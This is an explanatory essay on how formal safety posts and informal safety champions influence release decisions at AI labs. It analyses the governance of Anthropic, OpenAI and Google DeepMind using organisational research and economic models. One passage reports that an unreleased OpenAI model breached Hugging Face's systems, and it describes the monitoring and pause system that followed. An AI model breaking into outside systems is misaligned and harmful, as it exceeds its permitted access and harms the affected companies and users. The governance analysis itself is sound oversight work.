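# Formal safety roles and the informal influence of safety champions in AI labs

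## What is the difference between a safety post and a safety champion?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two kinds of people at these labs can delay or change a release for safety reasons. Some hold a safety post, which is a job or committee seat that gives them a say in the decision under written rules. Others are safety champions, who push for caution beyond what their job requires and whose colleagues listen to them. When one person is both, people have little reason to ask whether that person's influence comes from the post or from being a champion until someone else takes over the job.

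The powers of a safety post come mostly from the lab's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. Under a typical framework, a company whose model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve policies provided for some oversight of how the company carries out the policy. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four main dimensions, one of which was risk governance.

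The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some companies are now legally required to have them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a framework. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law counts a model as frontier if its training uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that deal with safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When California's legislators narrowed their bill, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Company employees therefore still do much of the checking.

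### Formal authority and informal influence

Formal authority is the right, given by a written rule to whoever holds a post, to decide, approve, block or advise. Informal influence is the ability to change other people's decisions through trust, expertise, reputation or relationships, without such a rule.

In "The Bases of Social Power" (1959), the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven gave the best-known list of the sources of such power, naming five. Someone with reward power can give others what they want, such as staff or computing time, and someone with coercive power can punish them. Legitimate power rests on others accepting that a person has the right to ask, as when a product team waits for the head of safety's signature because the framework requires it. Expert power comes from the belief that a person knows more about the matter. Referent power comes from personal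 regard, the wish to be like someone or to keep their good opinion. In 1965 Raven added a sixth base, information, where the evidence itself persuades people, regardless of who presents it.

Reward, coercion and legitimacy mostly stay with the post. A new head of safety has the budget, staff appraisals and authority to sign off decisions from the first day. Expertise and personal regard leave with the person. Power based on information is split, since the successor inherits access to the test results and a place in the meetings, but not the predecessor's relationships with colleagues who used to mention a worrying result over lunch. There are exceptions to this division. A threat to resign is a form of coercion, but it only works for somebody whose departure would hurt. A grand title also leads people to presume that its holder has expertise. French and Raven also defined the bases of power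 by what the other party believes, so a successor who knows exactly as much as the predecessor has less expert power until colleagues find that out.

The predecessor had standing, the credit a person has built up with leaders and colleagues, which leads them to take that person's warnings seriously. Hospitals offer some evidence that standing matters more than a title. *Perspectives on Clinical Champions Implementing Hospital-Based Opioid Treatment in US Hospitals*, a 2026 study of hospitals introducing treatment for opioid addiction, reports that participants thought a champion's job title was less important than being a respected insider with established relationships. One champion had spent many years at the hospital and knew most of the doctors on its wards. These are people's impressions of why a project went well, and nobody measured how the same project would have gone under a newcomer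 with an impressive title.

A champion's standing also depends on other people. In *Making implementation science more real*, Sarkies, Francis-Auton and colleagues (2022) studied a large reform of Australian hospitals and proposed, as a preliminary theory, that local champions work by drawing on the ties and credibility they already have. They warned against expecting the same influence where staff turnover is high. It seems to follow that a champion who stays can lose standing if the colleagues who granted it leave.

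Economists have described the same gap between rule and influence more exactly. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority from real authority, the effective control over a decision, which may lie with an adviser whom the formal decision-maker follows. Their model has a boss, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks into the options and recommends one. The boss masters the case with probability E and then picks the option she likes best. If she has not mastered it, she does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to pick blindly, provided he is informed, which happens with probability e. Her expected payoff is

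EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is what her favourite option is worth to her, g(E) is the cost of informing herself, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of B she can expect from the option he prefers. The subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e. If a chief executive has time to master one case in five and the safety adviser masters nine in ten, the adviser settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the decisions without a formal right to settle any.

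Overload and urgency both raise that figure in the model, and a chief executive with a long test report and a launch the next day faces both. But the arrangement depends on α, the match between the two parties' aims, which Aghion and Tirole take as given and assume the boss knows. An actual leader has to guess from experience whether an adviser is well informed and wants roughly what the company wants. An adviser's standing is more or less a favourable guess on both points, and the leader has much less evidence for judging a new adviser in the same post.

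The model also applies to safety posts in the other direction. Someone with the formal right to approve releases may have so many to review that approval becomes automatic, and the product team that wrote the proposal then holds real authority.

### Where the idea of a champion comes from

The management scholar Donald Schon introduced the word "champion" to the study of innovation in *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963). The article, published in Harvard Business Review, is about why inventors found it so hard to sell truly new products to the American military, and about resistance to new ideas in armies and firms. According to Smith's *The Politics of Innovation*, Schon cited about fifteen major innovations in which an individual had played a pivotal part. He thought the role demanded exceptional conviction, persistence and energy. A 1980 definition by Modesto Maidique, which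 Smith quotes, added the willingness to risk one's position or prestige for the idea. People took on the role themselves, and it was usually neither senior nor a defined place in the hierarchy.

*Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations* (Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 85 articles and found consensus that a champion promotes an innovation vigorously, against resistance and at some risk, but no uniform definition. The articles credited champions with 56 different traits. Researchers also disagree about whether a manager can be a champion. Some exclude managers by definition, and others look for champions near the top. *Raising Radicals*, a study of Fortune 1000 firms, found support for both patterns, and also for a dual role in which one senior person champions a product and sponsors it within the organisation. The broader definition suits AI labs better, because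 excluding managers would rule out any head of safety.

Organisations have started to appoint champions. In *Changing hearts and minds*, Weiner, Meza and colleagues (2024) note that champions were historically people who took up a cause they believed in, whereas many hospitals now assign the role. They propose that champions need credibility to be effective, and that this probably depends less on expertise in the subject than on a reputation for having pushed earlier ideas through. Nine experts rated their account of how championing works as highly plausible overall, but these ratings do not test the theory. In *A conceptual model to guide research on the activities and effects of innovation champions*, Shea (2021) found little evidence on whether appointed champions do better or worse than self-chosen ones. Shea also doubted that the two kinds are always distinct, since leaders may appoint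 somebody who is already acting as a champion.

This research only partly fits safety work. Schon's champions fought inertia to get something new adopted. A safety champion who wants a lab to adopt a new test is in much the same position, but one who wants to delay a launch is trying to slow work already under way, and findings about the first task may not apply to the second.

Managers and whistleblowers are easy to mistake for safety champions. A manager has formal authority to direct people, but becomes a safety champion only by pressing for more caution than the job requires and being listened to. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing, either internally or externally. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* describes internal whistleblowing as telling someone about an illegal or immoral practice in the hope that they will change it, and external whistleblowing as going to the press or a government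 agency, often after the organisation has discouraged internal reporting. Champions more often argue about lawful matters of judgement, such as whether a test was thorough enough. The law also treats the two differently. Senate Bill 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Champions persuade people partly because everyone knows who is giving the warning, whereas anonymous whistleblowers have to rely on their information alone.

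Shea lists membership of the organisation as a common element in definitions of a champion. This separates champions from outside critics, who may know as much and say the same things in public. At a lab, membership matters in practice because outsiders see few of the internal results and are absent when the lab makes decisions. A champion who resigns and keeps giving warnings becomes an outside critic, despite having the same expertise.

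Much of a champion's daily work inside a company is issue selling, the efforts of people below the top to get leaders to notice a problem and see it in a certain way. A post can make this easier but is not required. Masaru Ibuka, Sony's co-founder, was honorary chairman without executive responsibility when he came across a small stereo tape player that the engineers had written off. He could not order its development. In Smith's account, he went to Akio Morita, the chairman, who won approval from the executive committee the following week, and the machine became the Walkman.

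### Four combinations of post and standing

A person can have a formal safety post, informal standing, both or neither. In an invented example, a lab's framework gives the head of safety the right to make a written recommendation before each release, and the chief executive decides. A model is due out on Thursday. On Monday, a test of whether it helps novices with biological weapons gives a borderline result, and an employee, Mara, concludes that the lab needs two more weeks to check its safeguards. Mara is right in every version of this example.

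| Mara has | What happens in the invented case |
|---|---|
| The post and standing | The recommendation to wait goes to the chief executive, who has not read the test report but trusts Mara's reading of it, and postpones the launch. |
| The post without standing | The same recommendation reaches the same desk. The chief executive asks the head of product for a second opinion, and the model comes out on Thursday with Mara's objection on file. |
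| Standing without the post | No rule puts the result in front of Mara. A colleague happens to mention it on Wednesday, Mara telephones the chief executive, and the launch slips. |
| Neither | Mara posts a worried message in a staff channel. Two people agree with it, and the model comes out on Thursday. |

The outcome of the third version depends on luck, because Mara would have heard nothing if the colleague had kept quiet. Unlike standing, a post guarantees its holder the information and a hearing. The second version would end differently if the framework let the head of safety block a release instead of only advising on it. Mara could then stop the launch without anyone's trust, at least until the chief executive changed the rule or replaced her. Standing also does not inherently favour caution. If Mara had been trusted but had misread a harmless result, she would have caused a needless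 delay, and in a lab where the chief executive trusts the head of product more, standing speeds releases up.

Managers who have seen one person hold a formal post and also have informal influence tend to like the combination. *The conceptualization of champions and their role in healthcare resilience* (Ree, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and workshops with 55 managers and staff of Norwegian hospitals, nursing homes and a homecare service. Participants described champions as people with a lot of informal power, some of whom also held formal roles as coordinators or specialists. One manager called it "amazing when these two roles can be combined". Participants also described projects that faltered badly when the champion fell ill or left. This is champion dependence, where a practice continues in an organisation only because one person keeps it going.

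When somebody like the first Mara leaves an AI lab and the lab appoints a replacement, the organisation chart looks the same. The framework still requires the recommendation, and a qualified person still writes it. The lab may have lost nothing, because the successor may arrive with a reputation from elsewhere, or the practice may have become routine enough to run without a champion. But the lab may also have moved from the first row of the table to the second. An outsider would struggle to notice, because a leader who follows a trusted adviser looks just like a leader who had already decided to wait.

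## What can the holders of safety posts decide under AI labs' written policies?

At Anthropic, a safety officer shares the final decision on a model with the chief executive. At OpenAI, a safety committee gives advice, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Mara's invented post carried the right to make a recommendation before each release, so it was closer to a seat on OpenAI's committee than to the Anthropic officer's job.

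### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, took effect on 8 July 2026. It commits Anthropic to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, took the post in 2024. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and oversees whether the work gets enough resources. The officer also deals with reports of breaches and makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. This last power may matter a good deal, because the policy uses phrases such as "significantly more capable", which somebody has to apply to particular models.

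Many of the formal decisions concern the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. The company's experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then receive the draft and comments, and together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its mission. The board and the Trust therefore usually learn of the decision only after the two have made it.

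Anthropic's board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its own models add comparatively little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. This extra check is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure can make that argument almost whenever a rival is close behind. But someone has to judge whether the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, and the policy does not assign that judgement to the board or the Trust.

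It is also unclear whether the officer can stop a release alone. The natural reading is that the officer can refuse, because the officer and the chief executive make the determination together and approving decisions is one of the officer's listed duties. However, the policy's governance section has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and it does not specify who appoints the officer, for how long, or who may remove them. If the officer refused, the chief executive could dispute whether the policy allows it, although the officer is also the person who interprets the policy.

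Anthropic used to settle more of these cases in advance with a fixed rule. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, decisions have depended more on how the chief executive and the officer judge the risks and benefits. This gives the officer more discretion, but fewer firm commitments to cite in an argument with a chief executive who wants to continue.

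The officer appears to be able to force an outside review in one situation. If Anthropic concludes that a model could automate AI research to the degree the policy describes, and the public Risk Report omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk, the company must show a fuller version to at least one external reviewer. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can judge a report to be "significantly redacted" in this way, and presumably any one of them can do so alone. The Trust can also ask for an external review in other cases, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic added these two powers in April 2026, along with a duty to brief the Trust regularly, according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). They do not allow the Trust to halt a release, but they give it a source of information about the risks other than the executives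 whose decision it is reviewing.

Other provisions deal with the officer's own conduct. Staff can report a suspected breach to someone other than the officer, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. A fairly large number of employees could therefore notice if the officer were careless, but they could only complain about it.

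The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were clarifications, and those made in April strengthened outside scrutiny, but with revisions this frequent, a formal power at a lab can be created after the model it applies to.

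### OpenAI's advisory group, leadership and board

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs automated tests before releasing a covered model and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold or asks for deeper research, such as trials with human experts. The thresholds are "High", for capabilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical", for capabilities that would create a new kind of threat. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff then describe the planned safeguards in another report. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stricter conditions.

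All these recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, and even during development for a model with Critical capability. But how strict this requirement is depends on the leadership, which makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

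Under OpenAI's framework, leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, which it may renew, so a chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can let those terms expire. Leadership also appoints the chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. The post is meant to rotate, which brings in new perspectives and makes the group less dependent on one chair, but also gives each chair little time to build standing.

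The group makes some decisions itself. It has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and none of the procedure applies to a model that isn't covered. It also chooses when to request deeper tests of a model that may be close to Critical capability. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. A chief executive can overrule the group, but some employees would be able to find out.

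The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the company's leadership. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. These are strong powers, but directors are part-time and learn about a model mostly from the people whose decision they would be reversing. They would probably look into a decision only if someone inside the company gave them a reason to.

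The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In the group's view, the most important is that directors must take only the company's mission into account when they make safety and security decisions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told Fortune (2025) that some of the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could remain words on paper. He was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee chaired by Zico Kolter could hire its own staff. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, to which the committee belongs, so at least one director can understand technical reports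 without help.

OpenAI gave some of its staff a more immediate power in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Because uncertainty is enough reason to stop, an engineer on one of these teams does not need a reputation to get a run stopped. However, the power covers only the work that triggered the alarm, and somebody else may later decide that the work can resume. OpenAI also paused a type of training for two weeks on models meant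 for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold, but it did not name the person or committee that had decided this when it announced the measures.

The framework for releases changed more slowly. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. During those weeks, staff were applying rules that OpenAI had expected to update before it had a Critical model.

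When written policies don't cover a decision, people rely on what they believe their superiors want. Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their account of such a case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote in October 2026 after OpenAI had dismissed them from its safety staff. They wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Meanwhile, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, on the understanding that senior people at OpenAI supported this. If their account is right, Balesni had informal backing for the work but no written authority to do it, and informal backing is hard to prove once it is withdrawn.

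### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on councils rather than a single named officer. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, a corporate governance body must review and approve a response plan. The framework lists three councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but does not specify which one handles a given case. A council that approves plans has more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But outsiders cannot tell from the framework who sits on the council, how it votes, or whose objection would be enough to delay a launch. One person's departure probably also weakens a council less than it weakens a post held by a single officer, unless the other members were simply following that person.

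### What the law requires

GovAI notes that California and the European Union both drew on the labs' voluntary frameworks when they wrote their rules. Perhaps for that reason, the rules leave companies a lot of freedom in how they distribute power. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer's framework must describe the internal governance practices the company uses to make sure it follows the framework. The developer must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law does not require companies to have a safety officer or to get approval for a release from anyone independent of the chief executive.

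The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing how the company handles the gravest risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that it works. A company can satisfy the Code by giving oversight to a board committee, risk management to the executives whose work creates the risks, monitoring to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, and assurance to someone like the head of internal audit. The executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. This rule is meant to separate that executive from those who benefit from taking the risks, but the Code does not give the executive a veto.

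OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet these legal duties, assigns responsibility mainly to companies within the group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European Code, and the Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. This helps regulators identify which company to pursue, but employees cannot learn from it whose objection counts shortly before a launch. For that, the document refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate.

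The Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to the legal document. The head of preparedness is included even though the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's lawyers run the process and determine which updates the document needs. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", a weaker term than approval.

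OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their detailed safety rules separate from the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses the definitions in Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance documents. The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under it. It is much less certain whether a company would break the law by ignoring an internal officer or committee whose powers appear only in a voluntary policy, and a brief cross-reference like OpenAI's leaves this open to dispute.

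### Deciding, blocking, advising and being informed

The table sorts the powers by what their holders can do about a model. "Block" covers any right to prevent, reverse or suspend a decision, even if someone else can later lift the block.

| Holder | Written power | What the holder still needs persuasion for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly | Decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether plans go ahead | Reaching agreement when they differ |
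| Anthropic's officer alone | Block, on the natural reading of the duty to approve | Making a refusal stick against the chief executive |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Block when the case rests largely on marginal risk; otherwise be informed after the decision | Getting executives to reopen an ordinary decision |
| OpenAI's chief executive or delegate | Decide on every release and accept remaining risk | Keeping the board from stepping in |
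| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise on releases; decide whether an unclear case falls under the framework | Any delay, condition or refusal |
| OpenAI's board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Be informed, and block by reversing a decision | Getting staff to bring problems forward early |
| OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | Block flagged activity if they cannot clear it within 30 minutes | Keeping the work stopped, or changing the plan behind it |

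Persuasion matters most for OpenAI's advisory group, which has the most detailed knowledge of the risks but no right to stop a launch. But even the strongest blocking powers in the table have no effect unless someone is willing to use them. If a board has never reversed a chief executive's decision, the decisions may have been good, or the board may be reluctant to intervene. Staff who want a delay have to guess which explanation is right, and they will often find it easier to convince the chief executive than to provoke a confrontation between the chief executive and the board.

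### How an adviser can end up deciding

A chief executive who always follows the advisory group has in practice handed it real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, as long as the two parties' interests are close enough, the adviser prevails whenever only the adviser has mastered the case, which happens with probability

(1 − E)e

Suppose a chief executive understands 30 per cent of the cases (E = 0.3) and the safety adviser understands 80 per cent (e = 0.8). The chief executive decides 30 per cent from her own knowledge, the adviser prevails in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent, and neither understands the remaining 14 per cent. If the adviser leaves and the successor understands only 40 per cent of the cases, the successor prevails in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28 per cent. The framework is unchanged, but the adviser's share of the decisions has halved, and the share of cases that neither person understands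 has tripled to 42 per cent.

What happens in those cases depends on the default. Aghion and Tirole assume that an organisation does nothing if nobody is informed, because an uninformed choice could be disastrous. A lab with an announced launch date might well launch anyway. Written rules can change the default. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work stops unless the teams can clear it, so it also stops when they don't know enough to decide. But under the Preparedness Framework's rule for releases, the leadership can go ahead without the advisory group. A weak successor in a safety post therefore does less harm to safety where the default is to wait.

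The condition that interests be "close enough" is also easier to meet in the model than at a lab. An uninformed leader in the model follows the adviser if she expects to gain anything, because her alternative is doing nothing. A chief executive who rejects a proposed delay can launch instead. If she values the delay at 60, given her view of the adviser's judgement and aims, and launching on time at 40, she waits. If a competitor is then about to release a similar model and she now values an immediate launch at 70, she overrules the adviser, who loses real authority despite being as well informed as before.

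So far the example has kept E fixed, but a leader can respond to a weaker adviser by studying the cases herself. The payoff formula given earlier implies that she stops studying when a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, which is where

g′(E) = B(1 − αe)

The right-hand side grows as e falls, so she studies more when the adviser knows less. Suppose her favourite option is worth B = 1, the match between their aims is α = 0.75 and the cost of studying is g(E) = 2E²/3. With the old adviser she chooses E = 0.3, as before. With the successor she raises E to 0.525, and the successor prevails in 0.475 × 0.4 = 19 per cent of cases, even fewer than the 28 per cent above. Her extra study reduces the successor's influence but helps the company, because at least one of the two now understands 71.5 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent without it. That is still fewer than the 86 per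 cent under the old adviser.

The successor then also has less incentive to investigate. In the model, the adviser gains from investigating only if the leader has not already made up her mind, so each increase in E makes his research less worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole's remedy is to give the adviser the formal right to decide, which encourages him to investigate but takes control away from the leader. A lab that wanted a new safety adviser to investigate thoroughly could do the same. Anthropic's policy partly does this through the officer's role, since someone whose approval the company needs has a reason to study the case even when the chief executive has already formed a view.

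The model's most important omission for safety posts is trust. Suppose a successor knows as much as the predecessor (e = 0.8), but the chief executive has worked with the successor for only a month and follows an informed proposal half the time. Adding this factor to the formula gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28, the same figure as for the successor who knew half as much. More training or staff would help a successor who lacks knowledge, but one who isn't yet trusted needs a record of being right, and may have to wait for enough difficult cases to build one. An outsider who sees only that the lab follows its safety adviser less often than it used to cannot tell which problem it has.

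Both the leader and the adviser may also have conflicts of interest. B measures what the leader wants, which may differ from what is good for the public. If an early launch would raise the value of her shares, she may choose it even when fully informed. The adviser may own shares too, or may hope for reappointment. Anthropic's policy bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but has no such condition for the Responsible Scaling Officer. Members of OpenAI's advisory group depend on the leadership for their seats. An adviser in that position can increase the acceptance rate of their proposals by proposing what the leader already wants. The formula would count this as real authority, even though the adviser had changed no decisions.

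## How do people without the final say get leaders to act on a risk?

If a chief executive follows only half of a safety adviser's sound proposals, citing the safety framework won't solve the problem. The adviser has to persuade, and so does an engineer who has no safety post but has seen a worrying test result. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, 1993) is the standard account of how people do this. It is based on the idea that no issue is important or strategic in itself. Leaders can attend to only a few problems at a time, and which ones they take up depends partly on who argues for them and how. The paper is theoretical, with no data of its own, and it is about middle managers rather than scientists, but an employee at an AI lab faces much the same choices.

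### The choices a seller makes

People without the final say first decide whether to raise an issue at all. They weigh the chance that leaders will respond against image risk, the danger that others will think less of them for speaking up. A researcher who expects no response has little reason to accept even a small risk of looking foolish. Leaders who ignore several warnings may therefore hear fewer later, and could easily conclude that there are fewer problems.

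Someone who decides to raise a risk has to choose how to frame it. If a test suggests that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, a researcher can present this as a danger to the public, a breach of the company's own framework, or a fault that will cost more to repair after the launch. The frame affects who feels responsible, since lawyers deal with breaches and engineers with faults. It also affects what leaders will accept as an answer. If the researcher calls the problem a threat to the company's reputation, the company may respond with a press statement.

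University of Michigan News' *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, which summarises advice from Ashford and James Detert, recommends suggesting specific fixes along with any problem. This makes it easier for a leader to agree, and suggests that the person raising the problem has thought about the consequences. But nobody knows how to fix some of the gravest problems with AI models, and a company where people only raise problems they can solve would never discuss these. A researcher can partly get around this by proposing a next step instead, such as two weeks of further tests.

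People raising a risk also choose whom to involve, and whether to make their case in private or in front of others. Allies bring knowledge and show that more than one person is worried. But a letter with forty signatures can look like a revolt, and a leader who has just defended a launch date to the whole company will find it harder to back down in front of everyone than in private.

Ashford and Detert, in *Get the Boss to Buy In*, describe an engineering manager they call John Healy, who wanted his energy company to adopt a safer and cheaper system for cleaning gas. His general manager had chosen the existing system only a year before. In his presentation, Healy mentioned that user reviews of the new technology had appeared only in the past few months, so the general manager could change course without admitting a mistake. He also brought a detailed comparison of the two systems at similar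 plants. A safety researcher could likewise make it easier for a chief executive who has already announced a release to change course, by stressing that the test result is new. However, Healy's proposal also saved money, whereas a safety researcher often has to ask the company to lose some.

Dutton and Ashford distinguished whether leaders pay attention to an issue from whether the person who raises it gains or loses credibility. Leaders can take up a problem and still resent the person who forced it on them. Credibility carries over to the next attempt, so someone who cares about several risks has a reason not to raise some of them.

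Researchers on issue selling have counted new roles and task forces among the signs that leaders had paid attention, so a safety post can be the result of earlier issue selling. Companies also create posts because a law requires them or a competitor has one, so the existence of a post doesn't prove that a champion argued for it. If a champion did argue for the post, part of that person's informal influence has become formal authority, which the next holder will inherit. A new role is weaker evidence that leaders will act than that they have paid attention, because they can also set up a task force to stop hearing about a problem.

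Dutton and Ashford also argued that sellers favour less risky issues, which works against warnings of serious but uncertain harm. An engineer can safely report a reproducible bug. A colleague who warned that a model might help cause a disaster under untested conditions would be asking for an expensive delay, and might never be able to show that it was worthwhile. If both protect their reputations, leaders may hear only about the bug.

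### What makes people willing to speak

Researchers have mostly studied the first step, the decision to raise an issue, by asking people about it. In two studies, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues examined what middle managers consider when deciding whether to raise a strategic issue with top management. The favourable conditions the managers named most often were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture.

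People who trust the relevant decision-makers also tend to expect raising an issue to go better. In *Out on a Limb*, Ashford, Rothbard and colleagues (1998) analysed survey responses from more than a thousand women managers about raising gender equity issues at work. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates a chain of relationships at once. Managers who saw their organisation as supportive, and who had warm and trusting relationships with the key decision-makers, thought they were more likely to succeed and saw less risk to their image in trying. Both beliefs went with a greater willingness to raise the issue. Norms that favoured raising issues also helped, by reducing the perceived risk to managers' image.

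In the survey, differences between individual managers did not predict their willingness to speak up. If the same holds at AI labs, a cautious employee might speak up or keep quiet depending on who runs the company, and a lab could get more warnings without hiring bolder people. But the survey can't rule out reverse causation, since managers who had already won an argument with their leaders may have come to trust them as a result.

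Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (2002), in *Red Light, Green Light*, first explored which cues women managers looked for when they considered raising gender equity. The cues included the make-up of the workforce, the qualities of top managers and how exclusive the culture was. The researchers then ran an experiment in which they controlled the cues each person saw, and an exclusive culture had the strongest effect on willingness to speak. A lab where a small group of early employees makes the important decisions over dinner might similarly discourage newcomers, even if its framework invites everybody to report concerns.

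Both *Out on a Limb* and the experiment measured willingness, though, and people who are willing to speak up don't necessarily do so. Randel, Jaussi and Wu (2019), in *Observed Issue Selling*, surveyed 191 pairs of employees and supervisors at a large financial services firm in Taiwan. The employees rated how much time, effort and energy they would devote to convincing someone at work of an issue they cared about. In a separate session, the supervisors rated whether these employees convinced people at higher levels and persisted when they met resistance. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, so employees' willingness alone did not predict how much issue selling their supervisors had noticed.

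Randel and colleagues did find a link among employees who felt included in decisions. These employees reported that they were "in the loop" and that managers asked for their opinions on important issues, which is close to having standing. Employees who knew colleagues who had successfully raised issues were more willing to do the same, and among those who felt included, greater willingness went with more observed selling. The estimated effect along this whole chain was 0.09 (p = 0.04) for employees one standard deviation above the average in inclusion. For those one standard deviation below, it was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

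This is fairly weak evidence because it comes from one firm at one time, and the result only just met the usual threshold for significance. On its own, feeling included did not predict observed selling (the correlation was 0.04). The researchers suggested another possible explanation for the result, which is that employees outside the circle may try to sell issues without their supervisors recognising the attempts. If so, inclusion affects whether leaders notice a warning as well as whether people give one. A chief executive who sincerely reports that nobody objected to a release may have missed an objection from someone she wasn't used to listening to.

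### What makes leaders listen

In a 2001 study, Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues collected 82 accounts of issue selling from hospital managers to learn what the managers believed worked. The managers described how they packaged an issue, whom they involved and when they acted. They also relied on knowing who had influence in their organisation, how those people got on with each other, what counted as proper behaviour, and what the organisation was trying to achieve. A new employee would lack most of this knowledge, however good their technical judgement.

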